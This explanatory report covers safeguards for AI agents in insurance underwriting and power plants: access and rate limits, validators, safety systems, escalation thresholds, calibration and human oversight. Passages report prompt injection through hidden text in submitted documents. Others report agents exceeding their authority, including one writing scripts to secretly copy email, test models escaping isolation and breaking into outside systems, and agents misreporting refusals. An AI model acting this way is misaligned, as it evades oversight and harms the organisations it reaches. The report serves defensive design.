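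For power plants, CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system a permanent way back in. PUR-1's one-way data link works this way. Read-only access still leaves some risks, because an operator may act on bad advice, and an agent that can read confidential files and send email can leak them.

An agent also should not be able to change its own limits. An underwriting agent that can edit the guidelines could loosen a rule by mistake, and one that can edit its log could erase the evidence. According to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, banks are keeping passwords, activity records and critical security controls out of their agents' reach.

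### Authority limits and permitted ranges

An agent with write access still needs a limit on how much it can commit. An insurer might let it bind bakery policies with a liability limit of up to $1 million and send anything larger to an underwriter. The policy system should enforce this restriction by rejecting larger policies from the agent's account, whatever the agent's instructions are.

A limit on each policy does not limit the total. An agent allowed to bind policies of up to $1 million each could commit the insurer to $200 million of cover by binding 200 in a night. A cap of 50 policies a night would reduce this to $50 million. It would also reduce how many policies the agent could get wrong in the same way before someone noticed. Reuters reports that banks now limit how long an agent can keep working and how much work it can do.

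The equivalent in a plant is a permitted range and a maximum rate of change for each setpoint. A control system might reject steam temperature setpoints outside 530 to 545 °C and move the setpoint by no more than 1 °C a minute. A change from 540 to 530 °C would then take ten minutes, which gives an operator some time to notice. The rate limit has to apply per minute, not per command, or an agent could cross the whole range in 15 seconds by sending a one-degree change every second. A rate limit also slows necessary corrections, so engineers may allow faster changes in the safer direction.

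Checking that each setpoint is within its range does not catch every harmful setting. An agent that moves the steam temperature from 530 to 545 °C and back every half hour stays within the limits, but repeated heating and cooling can eventually crack thick metal parts. Two setpoints can also be acceptable separately but harmful together. For example, a high fuel flow combined with a low air flow leaves fuel unburned.

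### Validators

A validator is separate software that tests a proposed action before it takes effect. The researchers who tested language models on simulated plant faults have also published a guide to designing such systems. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, let the language model propose actions but never carry them out. For each proposal, the validator calculates a verdict:

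verdict = V(x, a, K, M)

Here x is the current state of the plant, a is the proposed action, K is stored knowledge about the plant (such as which valves exist and how they connect), and M is a model that predicts what the action would do. Only an accepted action reaches the plant. As in the group's fault-recovery tests, the agent can try again after a rejection until a fallback takes over.

The simulated reactor with deposits on its cooling surfaces shows why the type of validator matters. The reactor is overheating with its cooling valve already fully open. If the language model proposes a lower temperature setpoint, a validator that only checks rules will accept it, because the setpoint exists and the number is within range. If the validator simulates the proposal instead, the reactor never reaches that temperature because no more cooling is available, so the validator can reject the proposal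 and report the valve as the reason. If the model next proposes a lower flow of ingredients, the simulated reactor cools and the validator accepts the proposal.

Rule checks catch references to pumps that do not exist, steps in the wrong order and valves that do not match the chosen plan. These checks take almost no time, so the model can have many attempts. Simulations take longer, so the tutorial recommends fewer attempts and feedback on which limit the proposal broke, by how much, and which valve or pump caused it. For slow changes, it also recommends comparing the plant's behaviour with the prediction while the action is under way.

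The tutorial, which contains no performance figures, concludes that the validator, the stored knowledge and the existing safety layers affect a system's behaviour more than the model family does. That may be true of safety, but the choice of model can matter a great deal for recovery. In the group's tests, GPT-4.1-mini coped with the stuck cooling valve far more often than GPT-4o-mini, although both had the same validator.

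A validator can also approve a harmful action if its information is false. If it relies on a steam temperature sensor that has drifted low, its simulation starts from too low a temperature. Comparing predicted and measured temperatures later won't reveal the error, because the comparison uses the same sensor. A validator therefore needs at least one independent measurement.

In underwriting, a rule engine can play this role by sitting between the agent and the policy system and blocking any quote that breaks the insurer's guidelines. For the bakery, it might require wiring no older than 30 years, turnover below $1 million, and a premium no more than 5% below the pricing model's figure. If the pricing model gives $1,500, the lowest acceptable premium is $1,425, so the engine blocks a quote of $1,300.

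The rule engine will not block a quote based on a misread form. If the agent misreads the bakery's turnover as $60,000, the pricing model uses the same figure, and the quote passes every rule. The engine could catch the error by taking the turnover from another source, or by having separate software read the accounts. The engine also cannot apply a guideline that nobody has turned into a rule, such as one on fireworks.

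Forty bakeries beside the same river might each meet the guidelines, but one flood could damage all of them. Before accepting another, the insurer could simulate a flood with the new policy added to its existing ones and calculate the total cost.

Feedback after a rejection is riskier in underwriting than in a plant. A plant agent cannot change the temperature that the validator uses, but an underwriting agent often supplies the facts as well as the decision. If it learns that a quote was rejected because the wiring is too old, it may reread an ambiguous survey and record a more recent date. The insurer can prevent this by locking the facts before the rules run and letting the agent change only the terms of the quote.

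Repeated attempts also make a validator more likely to accept a bad proposal. If it wrongly accepts 5% of bad proposals, its errors are independent, and an agent submits up to five different bad proposals, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. If the validator always accepts the same kinds of bad proposal, the outcome depends on whether the agent submits one of those kinds.

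### The safety system

A plant's safety system is the last automatic barrier. On a boiler, it might have its own pressure sensors, logic and fuel shutoff valve. Because it shares none of these with the normal controller, it can still act when the controller, the agent and the validator are all wrong.

If an agent creates a dangerous situation once a year, and an independent safety system fails to respond one time in 1,000, an accident should happen about once in 1,000 years. Suppose that in 1% of dangerous situations, the fault that misled the agent also disables the safety system, perhaps because the agent and the safety system share a sensor. The safety system's chance of failure rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, and an accident should happen about once in 91 years. An agent with permission to change shutdown thresholds or switch off a trip would weaken the safety system's independence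 in the same way.

The risk of an accident also depends on how often dangerous situations occur. If ordinary control created one every ten years and the agent creates one a year, the risk is ten times higher, even with the same safety system. A plant owner should therefore count how often the safety system has to act after an agent takes over, and not treat each successful shutdown as proof that the arrangement works.

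Safety systems also respond only to the hazards their designers chose, at the thresholds they set. If the high-temperature trip is set at 565 °C, steam at 550 °C can wear down the pipes for months without triggering it. An insurer has no comparable safety system. It can stop an agent from binding more policies, but those already bound stay in force.

### When the agent stops responding

Plants can use a timer to detect when an agent has stopped responding. The agent sends a signal every few seconds, and if the signal stops, the ordinary control system takes over. That system might hold the last setpoint, return to a standard one or begin a shutdown. Holding the last setpoint is often safe for a few minutes, but may be wrong if the grid operator then asks for a different output.

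The fallback needs as much scrutiny as the agent. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety system that shuts the plant down or calls for manual intervention when the agent cannot find a valid action. In the paper's outline of the program, however, the latest action goes to the plant when the attempts run out, even though it has just failed validation. This did no harm in a simulated mixing unit, but in a real plant it would make the validator useless whenever the agent failed to find a valid action.

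If an insurer's agent stops, applications usually wait in a queue for an underwriter. If 200 arrive each day and the remaining staff can handle 50, the queue grows by 150 a day. One of Reuters's sources said banks were testing backup processes for work such as loan processing, because switching off an agent can disrupt operations. Banks are also reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect an agent and identify any processes it has started, since some of these might otherwise continue.

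A timer does not detect an agent that keeps responding but gives bad answers. CISA and its partners therefore recommend setting performance and safety thresholds below which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

### Introducing an agent in stages

Companies can also limit an agent by giving it control gradually. In Power Magazine, Ahmed Wafi of Schneider Electric recommends starting with advice that engineers and operators check, then moving to closed-loop control one loop at a time. The Fadhili gas plant expanded its use of learned controllers in a similar way. Before giving advice, an agent can run in shadow mode, making decisions that nobody acts on. The criteria in the table are suggestions, not an industry standard.

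| Stage | Evidence for moving to the next stage | Reasons to move back |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Sound decisions on ordinary and deliberately difficult cases | Unexplained errors on cases it used to get right |
| Advice | Recommendations that hold up under independent checks, and results that match predictions | Staff reject more recommendations, or results differ from predictions |
| One control loop or one small class of policies | Reliable operation in varied conditions, and a fallback that works in drills | An attempt to exceed access rights, more rejections by the validator, or more safety shutdowns |

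Shadow mode works well for underwriting because each application is largely separate. The insurer can compare the agent's decision with the underwriter's, then ask another underwriter to judge the disagreements without knowing which decision was the agent's. In a plant, the operator's action changes what happens next, so an agent in shadow mode never has to deal with the results of its own choices. Its ability to do so has to be tested in simulation before it gets control.

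Good results on ordinary cases are not enough to justify moving an agent closer to unattended operation. If 5% of applications are difficult, a trial of 300 will include only about 15 of them. Even if the agent gets all 15 right, its error rate on difficult cases could still be as high as 18%, because an agent with that error rate would get all 15 right about 5% of the time (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05). An insurer can add difficult cases from its archive to the trial, and a plant can simulate sensor faults, sudden load changes and unusual weather. Staff should also disconnect the agent on purpose to check that the fallback works.

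An agent needs a new trial before it takes on a larger or different task. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) notes that Summer Yue's real inbox was much bigger than the one she had tested her agent on. Similarly, an insurer that has tested an agent on bakeries should not assume it can handle restaurants or process files ten times as long.

An agent should also be retested when its language model changes. Vyas and colleagues recommend recording the exact model version with every decision and replaying past faults on each new version. The new version should pass if the validator accepts its actions, even if it words its answers differently. An insurer could replay old applications in the same way.

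The public evidence suggests that few power plants are close to running autonomously. ABB, a supplier of industrial control systems, rates plants from level zero (manual control) to level five (operation without people). Its energy technology leader, Cody Falcon, told Power Magazine that about 80% of ABB's clients are at level one or two. He attributes this to a lack of trust rather than to the technology. But operators may be right not to trust the technology while there is so little independent evidence that it works.

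### Documents that steer the agent

Someone who sends an insurer a document can include text meant to influence the agent, such as an instruction to treat the business as low-risk. The text may be invisible to a person who opens the file. This technique, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its instructions and the document as one stream of text and may not distinguish between them. Vyas and colleagues warn that prompt injection also becomes a credible threat in power plants once a model reads text such as procedures or maintenance notes.

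An insurer can reduce the risk by giving the model that reads documents no power to act. That model fills in a fixed form with the business's turnover, trade and number of staff, and separate software makes the decision from the form. Hidden instructions could still corrupt an entry, and applicants can lie, so the insurer also needs to check important facts against outside sources.

Filtering out hostile text would not stop agents from exceeding their authority. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents did so in 17.6% of runs with malicious instructions, but in 23.5% of comparable runs with only ordinary pressures. Training a model to resist manipulation may have side effects. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI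 suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour came from training against prompt injection.

### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the models had fewer safeguards than its public products. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July.

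Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the review found six affected runs across three incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic says the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner. The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

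Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident. SecurityWeek reports that 87% of the model's recorded reasoning treated the systems it attacked as part of the authorised exercise, and 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else. The session ended only when the model used up its computing budget.

Other cases involved more ordinary work. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research. Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had submitted a federal form despite instructions not to, according to Cross's *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (2026).

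None of these reports describes an incident at an insurer or a power plant, and several of the agents had instructions to break into something, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how often an underwriting agent would exceed its scope. They do show that a company can be wrong about what its agent can reach. Before switching on an agent, a plant owner should have someone try to reach the controllers from the agent's account and confirm that the attempt fails. An insurer should do the same by trying to issue a policy without going through the rule engine.

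Agents need their own accounts, with only the permissions their task requires. CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI system's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can tell who did what. According to Reuters, banks are studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials. If an underwriting agent could log in as a senior underwriter, the policy system would apply the underwriter's authority limit instead of the agent's.

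## When an agent should hand a decision to a person

An underwriting agent authorized to bind policies of up to $1 million has to hand anything larger to an underwriter. This handoff is called escalation, though insurers usually call it referral. A size limit doesn't catch errors on small policies, so insurers and plant owners need other triggers as well.

### What can trigger a referral

| Trigger | Example | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
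|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The bakery's wiring is more than 30 years old | Errors in any kind of case that someone listed in advance | Errors in cases nobody thought of, or where the agent misread the wiring's age |
| Confidence threshold | The estimated chance of error is above 2.5% | Errors in cases the agent rates as doubtful | Confident errors |
| Disagreement | Two models give the business different industry codes | Random errors, and mistakes that only one model makes | Mistakes that the models share |
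| Unfamiliar case | A turbine runs on a fuel mix absent from the training data | Errors caused by new conditions | Errors caused by false data that looks ordinary |
| Customer's request | A broker disputes the turnover on a quote | Errors that the customer can see and wants corrected | Errors in the customer's favour, such as a premium that is too low |

Disagreement between agents is a weaker trigger for handing a decision to a person than it looks, because agents can agree and all be wrong. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents built on three models to predict whether attempts at 100 difficult programming tasks would succeed. The three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. All three were therefore wrong together on about three-quarters of the tasks, and disagreement would not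 have triggered a referral. When the agents first had to look for bugs in the finished code, they agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

A trigger for unfamiliar cases can have the opposite problem and flag every case. Yu, Liu and Zhang tested one in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), using software that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. The trigger flagged any day more unusual than 95% of the days in the training data. At ten other river stations, that rule flagged every day in the data. Such a trigger could warn an insurer that its agent for bakery insurance has entered a new market, but it would not help underwriters choose which of the new applications to read first.

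### How likely an error has to be

A review is worthwhile when it prevents more loss than it costs. Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is wrong, L the cost of an error, c the chance that the reviewer catches it, and R the cost of a review. On average, a review prevents a loss of p × c × L, so the insurer should refer a case when:

p × c × L > R, or p > R / (c × L)

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculates the cost of review, R, as the reviewer's time multiplied by hourly pay. If an underwriter who costs $80 an hour needs 45 minutes, R is $60. If an error costs $3,000 and the underwriter has an 80% chance of catching it, the threshold for handing over the decision is 60 / (0.8 × 3,000) = 2.5%. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same rule for a reviewer who catches every error. Under that assumption, the threshold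 in this example would fall to 2%.

Suppose the agent rates a case at 1% when the true risk is 5%. The case stays below the threshold, so nobody reviews it. A review would have prevented $120 of losses on average (0.05 × 0.8 × $3,000), or $60 after subtracting its $60 cost. If the agent instead rates a case at 5% when the true risk is 1%, the review prevents $24 of losses on average, which is $36 less than it costs.

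The formula assumes that reviewers never turn a correct decision into an error. If they did so for 1% of correct decisions, and those errors were equally costly, the threshold would rise to about 3.7%. Yu and colleagues show that review makes decisions more accurate only if the reviewer is right more often than the software on the cases it refers. In one of their tests the break-even point was about 93%, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time would have lowered accuracy.

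Different errors also need different thresholds. If a wrong refusal costs the insurer only $150 in lost profit, the threshold for reviewing refusals is 60 / (0.8 × 150) = 50%, and the insurer will hardly ever review one. A bakery that cannot open without cover may lose far more than $150, but that loss affects the threshold only if the insurer counts it.

Referrals also delay each other. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues prove in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) that the best threshold depends on how many cases are already waiting. If one more referral delays other customers at a cost of $60, its total cost is $120 and the threshold rises to 5%. In their model, the software has to accept the AI's answer once the queue is full, but an insurer can more safely leave the application undecided. When underwriters have time for only a fixed number of cases, Yu and colleagues recommend reviewing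 those with the largest expected saving, which are not always the ones where the AI is most likely to be wrong.

Saketos and colleagues also point out that an agent's overconfidence can go undetected. Nobody checks the cases that the agent accepts, so the insurer never learns that a 1% error rating should have been 5%. Their method assumes the lowest accuracy compatible with the cases reviewed so far, so it tends to refer more cases until the evidence builds up. An insurer could also send underwriters a random sample of cases that the agent would have accepted, which would reveal the problem much faster than waiting years for claims. If 200 cases rated at 1% really had a 5% error rate, reviewers who catch 80% of errors would find about eight, instead of the one or two expected.

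### Whether agents know when they are likely to be wrong

An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 99% of the decisions it rates as 99% likely to be right should be right.

Most recent tests find that language models overrate themselves. Kaddour and colleagues had agents assess finished software fixes, and note that Barkan and colleagues found similar overconfidence on coding tasks in 2025. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models how confident they were in their answers to research questions. Khaitan's *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) used 87 unsolved mathematical problems.

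| Model | Task | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Software fixes | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software fixes | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software fixes | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Questions it rated at 90% or more | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Unsolved mathematics | 61.7% | 10.3% |

The mathematics result probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence, because the model chose problems that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving, which selects the ones where it most overestimated its chances.

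Calibration can change from one model version to the next. On large programming tasks in *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 overrated its final score by about 20 percentage points on average, while the later Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its score by more than 10 points. A referral threshold set for the older model would send too many of the newer model's cases to reviewers. A more capable model is also not always better calibrated. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often than a much smaller model on the same 300 questions, but its calibration error was about twice as large.

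The evidence closest to underwriting comes from lending. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight older or smaller models to predict several kinds of human decision, including whether a lender had approved a loan application. Each model then had to act on its prediction or escalate. The researchers inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated, and found overconfidence in 66% of the combinations they tested. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, estimating its accuracy at 80% when it was actually 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points on one group of loan applications and overestimated it by 27 points on one group of online comments. An insurer would therefore have to measure calibration separately for each class of business.

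The same models also needed very different levels of confidence before acting. GPT-5-mini tended to act when it was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, whereas GPT-5-nano referred about half of its cases even at 91% accuracy. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as a referral, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct referral decisions from 65% to 87%. After training, a small Qwen model made almost no mistakes when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be, but was right only about 84% of the time without that figure. Estimating the probability of error is therefore the hard part, since ordinary code can compare it with a threshold.

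An insurer can correct consistent overconfidence by having software replace the agent's stated 1% chance of error with the 5% measured in past reviews. This helps only if the agent rates its bad decisions lower than its good ones. Given one successful fix and one failed fix, GPT-5.2 Codex rated the successful one higher only 58% of the time, while random guessing would get 50%. Once corrected, nearly all its ratings would be close to its 35% average, and no threshold could separate the good fixes from the bad.

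### Whether agents stop and ask

An agent may carry on even after it has seen a problem. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task but refuse or ask a question in the other, because of a single change such as a missing detail. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, averaging 28%, and it is common in underwriting, for example when a form and the accounts disagree. In 74% of failures where the warning sign appeared during the work, the agent had already received it, so more look-ups would not have prevented those errors. The newest models might do better, since the test predates them.

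In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks, then gave agents a way to ask for them. Four models completed 86–91% of the database tasks when they had all the information, but only 5–39% when they had to ask. The test is strict, because missing one detail is enough to fail a task. Still, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61%, but nearly half of its questions were not about a real gap.

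When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the task description but not examine the database, it found only 11% of the gaps. An insurer therefore cannot rely on sorting easy applications from hard ones when they arrive. The agent also has to be able to refer a case to a person partway through, for example after a look-up finds a second address.

Training may help an agent judge when to hand a decision to a person. Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized model to ask better questions, and it then completed more tasks. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a small agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks in a text-based environment it would fail. Neither result shows that the same training would work for underwriting or plant faults.

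### Whether a person can respond in time

In a plant, even a correct referral can come too late. A person can prevent the harm only if:

detection + alert + diagnosis + action < time the hazard takes to develop

Suppose a feed pump weakens, and the boiler will be dangerously low on water ten minutes later. The times below are illustrative.

| Step | Operator in the control room | Engineer on call at home |
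|---|---|---|
| Software detects the fault | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| The alert reaches the person | 0.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| The person finds the cause | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| The person acts and the water level recovers | 1.5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Total | 7 minutes | 16 minutes |

The operator has three minutes to spare, but the engineer is six minutes too late. An agent that tries to fix the pump before alerting the operator therefore has at most three minutes to do so. Vyas and colleagues recommend limiting the number of attempts, but even a few attempts could take too long, so the agent also needs a deadline. The deadline should allow for slow responses, because a diagnosis that takes four minutes on average will sometimes take eight.

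If the times add up to more than the hazard allows, referring the decision to a person cannot protect the plant. The fallback or the safety system has to act first, and the person takes over afterwards.

### Alarm floods

Diagnosis takes longer when many alarms sound at once. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, describes an alarm flood as a rate too high for the operator to manage, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. An operator who needs four minutes for each alarm can deal with only two or three in ten minutes, and an urgent alarm may be among those still waiting.

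The best-known guidance on alarms is EEMUA 191, from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. According to ABB, it sets a limit of less than one alarm per ten minutes as a long-term average in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Emerson gives a looser target of one or two per ten minutes on average, with action needed above three, and says a plant should spend less than 1% of its time in alarm flood. *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (Operations Engineer, 2024) reports that the latest edition adds material on remote sites, which matters for unattended plants because one person may receive alarms from several places.

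An agent's referrals add to the workload of the operator who already handles the plant's alarms, so a plant owner should count them as alarms. Siemens (2021) cites a principle from ISA-18.2, an alarm standard, that anything requiring no response should not be an alarm. Under that principle, a message that the agent has successfully changed a setpoint belongs in the log. An agent could also reduce a flood of alarms by combining those from one fault into a single message. But it might wrongly include an alarm from a second fault, so the operator still needs access to the original alarms.

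### What a handover should contain

A message such as "Please review this application" forces the underwriter to start again. For the bakery whose accounts do not match its form, a more useful handover would be:

*The form describes a retail bakery, but page 4 of the accounts shows 70% of income coming from three supermarkets. Should we classify it as a food manufacturer? Outside records match the address and turnover. The broker has not received a quote. The current policy expires at midnight on Friday, and the business will have no cover after that unless we reply.*

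This request contains one specific question, the location of the evidence, what has already happened, and the deadline for an answer. The comparable quotes in Thoughtworks' marine proposal would also help. A plant operator would need the current readings, any changes the agent has made, the proposals the validator rejected and why, and the time left.

Ordinary software should fill in the list of actions from system records, because an agent's own account may be wrong. When Liu and colleagues tested agents on tasks that called for stopping, the agents acted and then claimed to have refused in 2.6% of runs. In another 17.8%, they did not act but never clearly refused or asked for help. To catch cases where an agent stops without saying so, an insurer can refer any case to a person if it has no outcome after, say, ten minutes.

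A clear handover also makes more referrals worthwhile. If it cuts the underwriter's review from 45 minutes to about 22, R falls to roughly $30 and the threshold drops to 1.25%.

### Too many referrals, or nobody to answer them

*READY or Not* (2026) tested an agent on medical qualification cases, and two kinds of referral policy sent averages of 49% and 53% of cases to a person. At that rate, the insurer with 200 applications a day and staff to review only 50 would still fall behind by about 50 a day. A heavy load may also affect how carefully reviewers check. Raising the threshold for referral shortens the queue but lets more errors through, and these are harder to notice because the cases never reach a reviewer.

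An unattended agent will also refer some decisions when nobody is at work, and it should not treat the lack of a reply as approval. If it refers the bakery at two in the morning, the insurer needs a rule for what happens until the office opens. The safest rule for the insurer is to provide no cover and tell the broker immediately, so that the bakery has a chance to arrange cover elsewhere. A power plant cannot leave a fault undecided until morning. If the first engineer does not acknowledge an alert, the system should call a second, and it should start the fallback while there is still time for it to work.

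## How well people supervise automated work

A referral helps only if the person who receives it checks the case properly and still knows how to do the work, and automation tends to make both less likely.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process can make its operators' job harder. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to people. The operator then has little to do on ordinary days but must take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than routine control.

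Operators lose skill without practice. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setpoint with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. Bainbridge reasoned that an expert who has spent years watching a screen may become a novice again. Operators also forget what they know about the plant, because people best remember what they use often. She noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later operators would not get this training.

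Operators who only watch also know less about what the plant is currently doing. Some operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator with ten minutes to stop a boiler running low on water doesn't have time to do that.

Operators cannot realistically solve this problem by paying closer attention. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people can watch a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Operators therefore need alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by correcting for it, as with the drifting steam sensor described earlier. If a company installed a computer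 because it makes better decisions than people, an operator cannot verify each decision in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, and said companies should not build a process without one if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Operators of the most successful automation may need the most training, because they get the least practice. A company that puts an agent in charge to save on staff may therefore have to spend some of the savings on simulators.

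Later studies support much of this, although manual skill seems to last better than she feared. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

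Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers several flight tasks at once while software monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about 82% of the software's failures when its reliability kept changing, but about 33% when its reliability stayed constant. People may therefore pay less attention to an agent that behaves the same way every day.

The clearest recent sign that people can lose skill when they work with automation comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

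There is less evidence from control rooms. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, cite a fall in the reported percentage of human error incidents from 49% to 41% as nuclear plants replaced analogue panels with digital screens. The screens also introduced new errors, such as operators losing their place in the menus. This evidence concerns displays, not AI agents, but it suggests that new technology can reduce errors overall while introducing new kinds.

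### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. People may miss a problem because the software does not flag it, or follow the software's advice when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found both errors in students doing a simulated flight task. When a computer aid failed to flag certain events, students using it responded correctly to 59% of them, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though their instruments showed it was wrong.

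Professionals do this too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
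| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Training people to use AI does not necessarily stop its errors from misleading them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Doctors who saw language-model advice with errors planted in half the cases scored 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors.

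None of these studies involved underwriters, who may be more or less careful than doctors. The earlier referral threshold of 2.5% is based on a reviewer catching 80% of errors. If the reviewer catches only half, the threshold rises to 4%, and fewer cases are worth referring.

People seem to supervise AI better when they have to think before seeing its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of presenting AI recommendations on 199 people. Participants relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first, wait for the recommendation or ask to see it than when they received it immediately with an explanation. They also liked the first three designs less. An insurer could have the underwriter enter a bakery's turnover from the accounts before the agent's figure appears.

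Making an independent judgement takes time. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer.

### How long reviewers have

Suppose an insurer's agents refer 1,200 cases a day to six reviewers who each work seven hours. The reviewers have 6 × 7 × 60 = 2,520 minutes in total, or 2.1 minutes per case if they take no breaks.

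That may be enough to read the agent's summary and click a button. To check the bakery's application, a reviewer would have to open the accounts, compare the turnover with the figure on the form, look at what the business sells, and find the relevant guideline. If this takes eight minutes per case, 1,200 cases take 160 hours and the insurer needs 23 reviewers. At the 45 minutes assumed earlier for a full review, it would need 129 reviewers.

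An average also doesn't show how reviewers divide their time. If they spent 45 minutes on each of the 30 most worrying cases, they would have one minute for each of the other 1,170.

An insurer in this position can hire more reviewers, refer fewer cases, or speed up each check with better handovers. If it does none of these, most of its decisions are effectively unattended, even though a person's name is on each one.

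### The Cigna and UnitedHealth disputes

Two American lawsuits concern this kind of nominal review. Both involve health insurers' decisions about whether to pay claims for care, not underwriting. The courts have not yet decided whether either insurer's reviews were adequate.

Cigna uses software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to review some claims. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) report, citing internal documents and former executives, that the company's doctors rejected claims without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told them. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* repeats their estimate that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

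Patients sued Cigna in 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "without meaningful medical review". Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* reports that Cigna called the suit baseless and said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

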